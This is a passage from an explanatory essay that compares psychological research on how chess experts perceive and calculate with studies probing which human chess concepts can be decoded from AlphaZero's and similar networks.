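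Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed another explanation for experts' advantage in recalling shuffled positions. Experimenters usually shuffle the pieces from a real game, so each side still has one king and a plausible set of other pieces. Experts could use their knowledge of which pieces normally remain. Vicente and Wang predicted that the advantage would vanish if the pieces were also chosen at random. Gobet and Waters tested this with 36 players, using boards that could have three black knights or the wrong number of kings. Stronger players still recalled more, as template theory predicts.

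### What a master takes in at a glance

Players may already be calculating within five seconds, so experiments with much shorter exposures offer the closest human comparison to a network's single pass. Gobet describes an experiment by Stephen Ellis in which players saw eight white pieces in common patterns on a 4 × 4 board for 150 milliseconds, less than a typical eye fixation. Class A players recalled 6.7 pieces on average, while players of class D and below recalled 4.5. In another experiment, masters saw a full board with 26 pieces for one second and placed about 70% of them correctly. Deliberate analysis is unlikely to explain the difference in recall between skill levels at these speeds.

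Recall tests mix perception with memory. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) separated the two better with a task that needs no knowledge of chess. A screen alternated between two versions of a position, with a brief blank in between, and the player had to find the one piece whose identity changed. An eye tracker followed the player's gaze, and the computer showed only the pieces within a circle around where the player was looking, replacing the others with grey blobs. It enlarged the circle when the player was slower than with a fully visible board and shrank it when the player was faster. The circle's final size measured the player's *visual span*, the area they could use without moving their eyes.

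The study included 16 novices, 8 intermediate players and 8 experts. On positions from real games, the experts had a much larger visual span than the other groups and found the change faster. On random boards, the three groups had similar spans. The random boards had the same occupied squares as the real positions, but the pieces were shuffled among those squares. The experts' advantage therefore depended on the relations between particular pieces.

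Reingold and colleagues also asked 40 other people whether a king was in check on a 3 × 3 board. Each trial began with the player looking at the centre square, which was always empty. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9% of trials, compared with 2.6% for intermediates and 1.6% for novices. When experts did move their eyes, they made fewer fixations and looked more often at the space between pieces, as if taking in a group of pieces at once. Experts and intermediates made fewer fixations when the pieces were shown as familiar chess symbols rather than letters such as Q and N, but novices did not, so at least part of this efficiency comes from experience with chess diagrams.

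The experts moved their eyes in 84% of trials even though the board had only nine squares. So despite their wider view, they take in much less at once than a network, which processes the whole board in a single pass.

Results on larger boards are broadly similar. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, by Charness, Reingold and colleagues, experts choosing a move made fewer fixations and larger eye movements than intermediates, and chose better moves in less time. Reingold and Sheridan (2023) extended the approach to detecting double check, in which two pieces attack the king at once, in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*.

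### Patterns or concepts

Some psychologists think this work gives too much weight to patterns of pieces. Holding argues that a master remembers the gist of a position, such as a set of familiar themes or a departure from a typical case, and uses it to work out where the pieces stood. When Hans Gruber let players ask questions about a position they had not yet seen, novices asked where single pieces were, while experts asked about plans, evaluations and how the game had developed. In other studies, masters described the opening or main plan after a brief look but almost never mentioned clusters of pieces. Gobet and Simon report that masters may find the clusters too obvious to mention, and that many clusters have no name.

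Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, measured conceptual knowledge directly by testing 79 players on chess facts. They also tested the players' memory for positions and their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They measured experience using databases of tournament games and a questionnaire about study and casual play. Knowledge and memory correlated at .67, which corresponds to about 45% of the variance. After controlling for experience, they found that knowledge still explained 16% of the variance in memory and fluid intelligence a further 13%.

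The 16% is evidence that memory and factual knowledge are connected by more than time spent on chess. But some people learn more than others from the same number of games. They could acquire both more concepts and more patterns, and controlling for hours and games would not remove that difference. Lane and Chang conclude that both concepts and familiar patterns contribute to memory. This is compatible with template theory, whose templates include links to plans and strategic ideas. Researchers still disagree about whether a player must recognise a pattern of pieces before reaching the concept. The 150-millisecond results favour patterns in the first moment of perception, but not necessarily afterwards.

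Categories that players can name are closer to the concepts that researchers look for in neural networks. In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 experts, 18 intermediates and 19 novices group tactical ideas. The players saw 15 diagrams that illustrated five kinds of motif, including forks, where one piece attacks several others, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. Each player compared every diagram with the other 14 and judged whether the two showed the same motif, making 210 judgements.

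In a sorting task run by Küchelmann and colleagues, experts' judgements formed clear groups of forks, skewers, pins and trapped pieces, while novices produced some mixed groups, such as a fork with a pin. The researchers had expected experts and intermediates to differ, but the two groups' structures were similar, scoring 0.84 on a measure where 0.68 marks significant similarity. The novices' structure was not significantly similar to either group's. Players learn these motifs in basic chess training, and the researchers counted anyone rated 1850 or above as an expert, so we can learn little from the results about what distinguishes a master from a good club player. The task also took 30 to 40 minutes, so it measured considered judgements rather than what players notice at a glance.

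### Recall and playing strength

Pattern memory seems to matter early in learning. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports a study by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues of 51 university students with between 6 and 24 months of basic training. The students reconstructed 20 real and 20 random positions after seeing each for five seconds, and did better on the real ones. Their recall of real positions was the best predictor of their estimated ratings, explaining 35% of the differences in rating. Scores on planning and mental flexibility tests did not predict the ratings. Visual working memory correlated with skill but was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included the other measures.

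The students had no tournament ratings, so the researchers estimated their strength from ten chess puzzles. The planning test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A poor correlation with that task doesn't show that beginners play without calculating moves. Good recall may partly result from playing well.

In an older experiment, Holding and Robert Reynolds showed semi-random positions to players rated from about 1000 to 2200. Stronger players did not remember the positions significantly better, but they were better at finding the best move. Gobet and Simon answer that a memory test covers only the starting position, whereas a player can recognise patterns in every position that comes up during calculation. This reply preserves chunking theory only by giving search a larger part in the explanation, since a first glance at those boards would have given stronger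 players little advantage.

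## How far expert players calculate

To study how much players calculate when they have time to think beyond a first glance, psychologists have recorded what players say while choosing a move and compared the quality of play in fast and slow games.

### De Groot's think-aloud experiments

Between 1938 and 1943, de Groot asked players to choose a move in an unfamiliar position as if in a tournament, and to think aloud as they did so. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) lists 22 players, from ordinary club members to the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. Some sessions took place on the ships that carried players to and from a tournament in Buenos Aires in 1939. De Groot had no tape recorder, so he wrote everything down by hand.

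Nineteen players saw position A, which came from one of de Groot's own games. White can win by giving up a bishop for a knight in the centre. If Black recaptures with a knight or bishop, White soon wins material. If Black recaptures with a pawn, the pawn blocks one of Black's bishops, and Black's remaining knight can't safely move. The grandmasters needed to see little more than this before playing the exchange, although proving a forced win takes much longer lines. Many of the weaker players never mentioned the move. De Groot thought they mainly struggled to consider it at all, because it gives up a strong attacking bishop.

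De Groot compared five grandmasters with five experts (strong Amsterdam club players). The grandmasters mentioned 35 moves on average, counting both sides' moves, and the experts 31. The deepest line averaged 6.8 turns for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. The grandmasters considered slightly more first moves (4.2 against 3.4) and decided sooner (9.6 minutes against 12.8). Four of the five grandmasters chose the winning move, but none of the experts did. De Groot concluded that grandmasters recognise much sooner which lines are worth calculating, and don't necessarily calculate deeper.

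With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in search. Euwe mentioned 76 moves and Alekhine 20, while the experts ranged from 16 to 61. With this much variation, a standard significance test would detect a difference between the two groups' averages only if it exceeded about 31 moves, which means the grandmasters would have had to mention roughly twice as many moves as the experts.

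The grandmasters may also have calculated less than in a real game. De Groot reports that they did not, or could not, concentrate on the problem for more than five to ten minutes. Alekhine ended one session by saying he would play his chosen move "in case of time pressure", implying that he would normally have analysed further. The Czech grandmaster Salo Flohr found thinking aloud so difficult that he repeatedly fell silent. Although the results are good evidence that grandmasters can find better moves without a much larger search, they therefore do little to show that grandmasters search no deeper in tournaments.

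### Deeper search in later experiments

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), Gobet gave position A to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. They thought aloud and had up to 30 minutes to choose a move. Gobet scored the winning move as 5 and a losing move as 0.

| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
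| Thinking time (minutes) | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Average depth (turns) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Deepest line (turns) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

The groups differed significantly in the quality of their moves, the number of first moves they considered and their average depth. They did not differ significantly in thinking time, the number of positions examined or the depth of the longest line. Average depth rose by about 0.6 turns for every 200 Elo points, so a player 400 points stronger would look only about one turn further ahead.

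Masters also stayed with one idea longer. They examined a single first move as many as 5.2 times on average before switching to another, compared with 2.3 times for class B players. This is the progressive deepening that de Groot had described. Theories that emphasise recognition predict this persistence and the smaller number of first moves. Theories that emphasise search predict that masters search more deeply and consider more positions. Gobet found greater average depth but not more positions.

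The deepest line, 23 turns, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player lacked the knowledge to judge the positions he reached, and so kept calculating until he arrived at a very simple ending.

Gobet also asked how well a player's rating predicted the quality of the chosen move. Rating explained 29.2% of the variation on its own, and 17.6% after he controlled for average depth, maximum depth and the number of positions examined. That 17.6% probably includes the effect of pattern recognition, but Gobet did not measure recognition directly. Better evaluation of positions, or calculation that players did not put into words, could also contribute.

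Other experiments found that the relation between skill and search depends on the players and the task. Neil Charness tested players rated from 1284 to 2004 and found that search depth increased by about half a turn per 200 points. Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to solve tactical positions. The masters, rated around 2200, examined 52 positions on average, while the international master and grandmaster examined only 23 and looked less far ahead.

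Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet chose very complex positions and found that stronger players searched much more. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, report that some measures of search were ten times as high as in earlier studies. In their view, experts rely mainly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have time. This would also explain why position A produced such small differences, since a master can judge the resulting positions without following them far.

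Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) estimated planning depth by fitting a computer model of selective search to players' moves, instead of using their spoken thoughts. They found that planning depth increased with expertise. The game was a variant of four-in-a-row, so the result supports a link between skill and planning in board games but does not show how far chess players calculate.

### SEEK and the role of recognition during search

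Holding argued that researchers had given recognition too much credit and search too little. In his SEEK theory (search, evaluation, knowledge), players choose moves by looking ahead and evaluating the positions they reach, using general chess knowledge to guide both. The theory does not require this knowledge to be stored as groups of pieces.

Dennis Holding thought chunking theory attributed a strong player's advantage to the first moves that familiar patterns suggest. If so, the theory would leave out most of the analysis. A player who immediately thinks of a promising sacrifice still has to check the opponent's replies and judge the outcome. Holding's experiments with Hal Pfau supported his emphasis on evaluation, because stronger players were better at judging both the current position and positions they anticipated during search.

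Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that chunking theory had included look-ahead from the start. Chase and Simon wrote in 1973 about the positions a player imagines, "These patterns in turn will suggest new moves, and the search continues." In the earlier example of a player considering 81 lines, familiar patterns would suggest the three moves at every turn, not only at the first.

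Gobet and Simon also criticise SEEK for leaving out essential details. Holding did not specify how players store their general knowledge or how quickly they search and learn. To explain strong play in fast games, he proposed that masters identify a goal and search selectively around it, but he did not explain how they find the goal so quickly. Chunking theory explains this speed by pattern recognition. The criticism shows that SEEK is incomplete, though search and evaluation could still account for much of the difference between players. Gobet and Simon accept that SEEK's general outline is compatible with chunking theory.

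Experiments by Saariluoma support the idea that familiar patterns direct the search. He gave masters positions with two forced checkmates, one short but unusual and the other longer but familiar. The masters usually chose the longer one. A search that tried every short line first would have found the shorter one. But both mates win, so a player who has found one has little reason to look for another. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the order in which masters consider moves than of how well they would search if they had to find the unusual mate.

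Chassy and Gobet describe another test, in which Bilalić and colleagues compared players in positions from openings they specialised in and openings they did not play. The players solved problems much better in their own openings, by about 200 rating points, enough to reduce a grandmaster to the level of a master. Their general ability to calculate was presumably the same in both cases, so much of their skill must depend on specific knowledge. However, specialists know plans and typical manoeuvres as well as patterns of pieces, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge.

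Eye movements suggest that experts remain selective while they calculate. In *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024) asked players to find forced checkmates of one to six moves on a real board. Experts made far fewer fixations in total than weaker players, but looked more at the relevant areas and at the empty squares between pieces. This fits Gobet and Simon's account, although a fixation doesn't reveal which future position a player is imagining.

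### The SEARCH model

Gobet's SEARCH model, from the 1997 paper *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, turns this account into a computer program. The model gets its moves from chunks, templates and rules of thumb, and it assigns a time to each mental operation. It also assumes that people lose details of the imagined board as they think further ahead.

Templates store new information quickly and fill in details that have faded from the imagined board. They also let the model jump from one type of position to another without working through every move in between. For example, a template for an opening might link directly to a template for an ending that often results from it.

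But templates also include evaluations, which can end the search early. In position A, a grandmaster can imagine three turns (bishop takes knight, the pawn recaptures, White moves the queen) and then judge that White is clearly better. A weaker player who imagines the same position but can't evaluate it has to keep calculating or drop the line.

The model predicts where moves come from and how deep players search. With 150,000 chunks, which Gobet treats as roughly grandmaster level, templates generate 62% of the moves, chunks 23% and rules of thumb 15%. Researchers would find it hard to check these percentages against think-aloud records, because players usually don't know what brought a move to mind. The predicted depth, which is easier to test, increases with skill as a power function. Gobet considers this consistent with the modest differences found in experiments.

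Saariluoma's strongest players searched less than his masters, which is harder to reconcile with a steady increase in search as skill improves. Gobet suggests that improving players first learn to associate patterns with moves, which lets them search deeper, and later learn to associate patterns with evaluations, which lets them stop sooner. This is plausible, but a theory with one mechanism that lengthens search and another that shortens it can fit almost any result. To be testable, it has to predict which effect will be larger for a given player and position.

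SEARCH also doesn't show that its mechanism would produce strong moves. In 1998, Gobet agreed with other researchers that nobody had yet written a program that both reproduced the recall experiments and played chess, let alone at master level. Matching human search depth is a weaker achievement than playing well, because a program could look as far ahead as a master while considering much worse moves.

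### What fast games can reveal

Recognizing a pattern takes a fraction of a second but searching through many lines takes minutes, so researchers have used fast games to estimate how much of a player's skill depends on recognition. If strong players keep most of their advantage when they have little time to search, that advantage should come mostly from recognition.

Bruce Burns applied this reasoning to blitz tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004). He predicted that blitz results would correlate highly with overall skill, and that the lack of time would reduce the differences between players, but less among stronger players. His data supported both predictions. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

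A high correlation means that players rank in nearly the same order in fast and slow chess. It doesn't show how much their play deteriorates in fast games, because the correlation would be the same if every player's moves became worse by the same amount. The players who search best in slow games may also search best in the few seconds available in blitz.

Memorised openings also complicate the interpretation of Burns's result. Chassy and Gobet analysed 76,562 games and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. A master can play these moves almost instantly in a blitz game without searching or recognising a general pattern. Burns's result shows that fast processes matter a great deal, but those processes include recalling memorised moves as well as perceiving chunks.

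*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) tested the claim that strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do. The study examined games on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. Differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits became shorter. If strong players depended especially on fast processes, they should have kept more of their advantage. The authors concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

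The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because players can keep nearly the same ranking while the gaps between them shrink. A smaller gap may mean that stronger players make better use of extra thinking time. It could also result from mistakes that have little to do with search, such as running out of time in a winning position.

Garry Kasparov was the grandmaster whose rating fell only slightly when he played several opponents at once, and his results raise a similar problem. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003), a later reply to critics, gives his median performance in these matches as 2682, with the middle half of his results spread over 203.5 rating points. The typical drop may have been small, but his level varied a good deal from match to match.

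### Grandmaster errors in fast, slow and blindfold games

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) measured the quality of individual moves rather than the results of games. They studied grandmasters at six annual tournaments in Monaco, where each pair played one rapid game and one blindfold game, in which they could not see the pieces. Chabris and Hearst compared both kinds of game with slow games between the same opponents, and counted a move as a blunder if a computer rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's own choice.

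| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | Similar to rapid | 7.63 |

The players blundered significantly less often in slow games than in the faster rapid and blindfold games. The difference between rapid and blindfold games was not significant. Chabris and Hearst took the first result as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. They also suggested that theories of expertise had neglected visualisation, the ability to imagine positions that are not on the board.

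Gobet replied that the same figures could support the view that skill depends on recognition. Thinking time fell by a factor of more than six, but the blunder rate rose by only 36.5%, or fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves. He argued that such a large cut in time should have caused more blunders if search were the key to skill. He also pointed out that chunking theory already included visualisation, since Chase and Simon had called one of their papers *The Mind's Eye in Chess*.

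Whether the increase counts as large depends partly on how it is described. A player who makes 40 moves a game would blunder once every five games at the slow rate and about once every three and a half at the rapid rate. Players at this level would care about that difference. But neither side in the debate had predicted how many blunders its theory would allow, and Chabris and Hearst did not measure weaker players for comparison.

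Gobet's argument also assumes that a sixfold cut in search should greatly increase errors, but as with speed chess, the loss of depth may be small. A player who examined all 30 legal moves at every turn would lose only about half a turn of depth, while one who considered three would lose about 1.6 turns. The selective player could therefore lose more depth than the exhaustive one, so a modest increase in blunders doesn't clearly favour selective search.

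Blunders are also a coarse measure. A threshold of 1.5 pawns mostly picks up tactical mistakes, while top players often lose through many smaller errors. Gobet also notes that the statistical test Chabris and Hearst used treats each move as independent, but one blunder may make another more likely.

The choice of chess engine also affects the count. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) analysed the same Monaco games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 9.02 in blindfold games. This difference was significant when measured per move but not per game. In the tournaments from 2002 to 2007, the rates were 5.84 in rapid games and 8.42 in blindfold games, and the difference was significant on both measures.

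Jeremic and colleagues show that grandmasters still play very well when they can't see the board, though worse than when they can. To find good moves without seeing the board, they must apply their knowledge to imagined positions. This is consistent with both Gobet's model of recognition during search and Chabris and Hearst's emphasis on visualisation. The study doesn't settle the dispute about thinking time, because it didn't reanalyse the slow games.

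The error rates are evidence against the simplest account of recognition, in which a player sees the right move at once and gains almost nothing from further thought. It is unclear from them how players use the extra time. A grandmaster with three minutes may examine more lines, recognise more patterns within those lines, or check a chosen move for mistakes. SEARCH predicts that extra time increases both recognition and look-ahead, so fewer errors with more time would fit both Gobet's theory and his critics'.

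### From the first move considered to the final choice

Moxley and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of extra thinking time more directly. They asked players to think aloud about positions for up to five minutes, then compared the first move each player proposed with the move the player finally chose. Stronger players proposed better first moves, but in complex positions players at all skill levels tended to improve on their first idea. Both results are what we would expect if players combine recognition with selective search.

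Even the first move a player mentions does not measure recognition alone, because players usually look over the position before proposing anything and may already have rejected several moves. In Gobet's experiment, this phase lasted 1.1 minutes on average for masters and 4.2 minutes for class B players. To compare human choices with a network's policy output after a single pass, researchers would need moves that people choose within a few seconds.

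*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) describes an experiment in which players chose a move quickly, then named other candidate moves, and finally chose the best one. The positions were either strategic, with long-term consequences, or tactical, with immediate ones. Less skilled players had more trouble with the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. We would expect the same weakness in a player who relied on recognition alone.

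## Which human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network

Psychologists infer what a chess player sees from recall, eye movements and speech. Researchers can record every number inside a neural network, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent. McGrath and colleagues (preprint 2021, journal version 2022) tested whether a simple formula could recover facts about a position, such as whether a player has both bishops, from the activations of a single layer of AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so any human concepts in its network had to come from the rules of chess and self-play.

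### Concepts and their labels

In this study, a concept is a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The bishop-pair concept returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a count, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or a score, such as Stockfish's rating of how mobile the pieces are.

Stockfish 8's evaluation code supplied 93 of the functions that calculated the labels. These cover the engine's total score and its 12 components, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and space, with separate versions for each side and phase of the game. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 functions for specific features, such as pins, forks, open files and isolated pawns.

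Many of these functions measure something narrower than what players mean by the same words. Stockfish's "space" depends on the number of safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, from the second rank to the fourth. "Imbalance" compares how many pieces of each type the two sides have, and gives a bonus for having two bishops instead of a bishop and a knight. "King safety" combines enemy attacks on the squares around the king, the shelter its pawns provide, and several penalties.

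### How a linear probe works

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicates. They generally used 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and another 30,000 to test it. For yes/no concepts, half the positions had the feature and half did not. Rare features had fewer training positions as a result, but always at least 50,363.

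They ran each position through the chess network and recorded a layer's 16,384 activations, z₁ to z₁₆₃₈₄. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

For a yes/no concept, the probe also applies the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the chess network unchanged. It adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

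average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

The first part measures how far the probe's answers are from the correct labels c. The second part, called an *L1 penalty*, penalizes every nonzero weight. A larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe *sparse*, so it relies on only a few activations. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 adjustable weights could fit coincidences in the training positions. The researchers also wanted to keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the concept itself, and its success would reveal little about the chess network.

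For numerical concepts, the score is

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. With an r² of 0.75, the probe's typical error is half that of always guessing the average.

For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1. A bishop-pair probe that is right on 90% of test positions would score 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, while tossing a coin would score about 0. The test data is balanced, so half the positions have a bishop pair. If only one in ten did, a probe that always answered "no" would also be right 90% of the time, without using the activations.

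### What the controls rule out

Every concept in the study is a function of the position, so the input already contains all the information needed to calculate it. The layers cannot add information, but they can make it easier to extract with a simple formula, just as unscrambling the pixels of a photograph makes it easier to recognise. A high score for a layer is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score from the input.

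For this reason, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and on the network before training, when its weights were random. Even a random network gives the probe more numbers to combine than the 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 in the input. For many concepts, probes scored low on both the input and the untrained network but much higher on the trained one, so training must have produced the difference.

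Another control trained probes to predict random numbers instead of chess concepts, and they scored zero. A new position contains no information about the random number assigned to it, so the probes would fail on the test set whatever the network had learned. The control confirms that probes can't score well just by memorising the training positions, but it doesn't show that a successful probe has found the intended concept.

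### What the probes found after training

The scores changed in different ways from the first layer of the trained network to the last.

| Concept | What the label measures | Pattern across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's evaluation of the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Queen capture | Whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen | Rises over the early layers to a high score |
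| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the player to move passed | Rises throughout the network |
| Threats | Stockfish 8's score for attacks on pieces | Peaks early, then falls |
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8's comparison of piece types | Peaks early, and probes cannot recover it from the last layer |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many of a player's pawns stand on the same colour as their only bishop | Low even at its peak |

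Stockfish's total score combines all of its hand-written terms. McGrath and colleagues fitted the probe to this score, so the result shows that AlphaZero's activations contain much of the information needed to calculate it. AlphaZero's own evaluation could still combine that information differently from Stockfish's.

Part of the rise over the early layers occurs because each convolution carries information only a short distance across the board. The first layers can detect a queen capture only when the attacking piece is close, while later layers can also detect captures from farther away.

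For many concepts, the score stops rising after about the tenth of the 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers choose moves or compute features not on their list. To look for such features, they searched the activations for recurring patterns without using labels. One pattern in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally. Another, in the third layer, matched the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square. The search produced 720 patterns, 36 for each layer, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

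### Mate threats and capturable queens

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude from the mate-threat result that training had built "at least a single-move lookahead" into the network. Representing the opponent's possible moves should help the policy output match the results of AlphaZero's search. In the journal version, they write more cautiously that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

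A mate threat depends only on the current position, so a network could detect one by working out the mating move and checking whether the king can escape. It could also recognise arrangements that usually allow mate, such as an enemy queen and bishop lined up against a castled king. A probe could score well in either case, so a high score doesn't show which method the network uses. A stronger test of whether the network uses the concept at all is to change the activations and see whether its move changes, as researchers later did with Leela.

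The probe's largest errors also suggest that the network takes possible captures into account. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) in which the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

The two engines handle captures differently, which may explain this. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore an imminent queen loss because the engine plays out captures before applying it. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange, so its value is more accurate if it allows for the coming capture. A probe that relies on the network's activations would then predict a better score for White than Stockfish's formula gives. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing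 the results, and it is based on only 12 positions. But they had not searched for a favourable example, because this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they examined.

A network does not seem to need a policy output to detect such threats. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied the small network that Stockfish 14.1 uses to evaluate positions, which outputs a score but no move probabilities. They compared it with the hand-written evaluation function that Stockfish 14.1 also contained, looking for positions in which the two favoured opposite sides. In the examples they inspected, the network was generally better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns that could promote, even though it did no search. AlphaZero's ability to detect threats may therefore come from learning to evaluate positions, rather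 than specifically from learning to predict the moves its search would choose.

### Why a low score can be misleading

The L1 penalty can make a probe miss information that the network spreads over many activations. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network with one activation per square that becomes positive when the opponent's queen stands there and can be captured. Together, these 64 activations would identify every such capture. But a sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often, and so miss captures elsewhere that the network had detected.

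The penalty also affects the comparison with the input. One custom concept counts material using the piece values in Shannon's formula. The difference in material between the two sides is a weighted sum of the input's piece grids, so a linear probe free to use every square would calculate it perfectly. The sparse probe did not recover it well from the input, but its score rose with depth in the trained network. Here the layers seem to have gathered scattered information into fewer activations rather than worked out something difficult.

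Similarly, counting a player's bishops in the input is nearly enough to detect the bishop pair, because a player with two bishops nearly always has one on each colour. Yet *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that in the AlphaZero results, the bishop pair was clearest in the middle to late layers.

Many low-scoring concepts involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty affects these concepts especially, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. The results therefore don't show that AlphaZero neglects pawn structure, which human players consider essential to strategy.

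When a score peaks and then falls, as it does for threats and imbalance, the later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or they may have stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) show in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that the second explanation is plausible. They trained a network to compress a board description from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. The 32 numbers therefore had to contain facts such as whether White had a queen. But as training continued, a linear probe became worse at recovering this fact. A small neural network used as a probe measured what the 32 numbers contained more accurately.

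### From decoding a concept to using it

High scores can mislead too, because a probe may detect something that usually accompanies the concept. Players tend to lose bishops as a game goes on, so positions with a bishop pair tend to have more pieces. If 70% of positions with a bishop pair had more than 20 pieces, compared with 30% of those without one, a probe that responded only to the number of pieces could be right 70% of the time and score 0.4. Testing it on new positions would not reveal the problem, because the same correlation would hold there.

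Researchers often cannot separate two chess concepts by changing one and leaving the other alone. McGrath and colleagues describe a queen that stands between its own king and an attacking piece. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so changing the "queen capture" label would also change the "check" label and several others.

They also tested how the concepts relate to the network's value output by fitting a weighted sum of concept scores to it. When they used only differences in piece counts, the weights for the trained network were close to the piece values in chess books. When they used Stockfish's broader terms, imbalance contributed almost nothing, which is consistent with the probes' failure to recover imbalance from the last layer. These results are also correlations. They show, for example, that the network's evaluations vary with material, but not which internal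 computation produces those evaluations.

The later study by Pálsson and Björnsson measured a concept's importance more directly, using the network in Stockfish 15.1. They removed all training positions where only one side had a bishop pair, retrained the network and played it against the normal version in 9,000 games. The retrained version was 21.7 Elo points weaker. When they instead removed positions where only one side had a pair of knights, the network was 10.0 points weaker. The probes had recovered the two concepts from the normal network almost equally well, so a probe's score is a poor guide to how much a concept contributes to playing strength.

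Across the six concepts tested, the correlation between the linear probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69. This is not statistically significant, because with only six concepts a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81. The removal method also has a weakness, because taking out positions with a bishop pair takes out whatever else tends to occur in them.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a version of AlphaZero that played Hex represented human concepts and whether it used them. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. One useful pattern is the *bridge*, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell would connect them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. The study covered nine such patterns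 from guides written for human players.

The Hex study used a stricter control than random targets. It kept the true labels but rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but separated pieces that had been neighbours. Each concept's score was the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on rearranged ones. The trained network still scored well on most patterns.

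To test whether the program could use the patterns that help a player connect, the researchers built 100 boards for each pattern. The program would lose on these boards unless it answered the opponent's moves correctly. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win. It did less well with *dead cells*, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Probes recovered dead cells less accurately than most other patterns, and the trained program still played useless moves in 25% of the tests. Such a move does no harm in a position that is already won or lost, so training did little to discourage it. A concept that helps people analyse a game may be much less useful to a program trained only to win.

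Even here, the evidence linking representation to use is incomplete. Lovering and colleagues did not show that the program misplayed a pattern on the same boards where its network failed to represent it. They also acknowledge that all the tests for connecting patterns involve stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain. A program that had learned the general idea of blocking such an opponent might pass many of these tests.

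### Engine terms and human judgement

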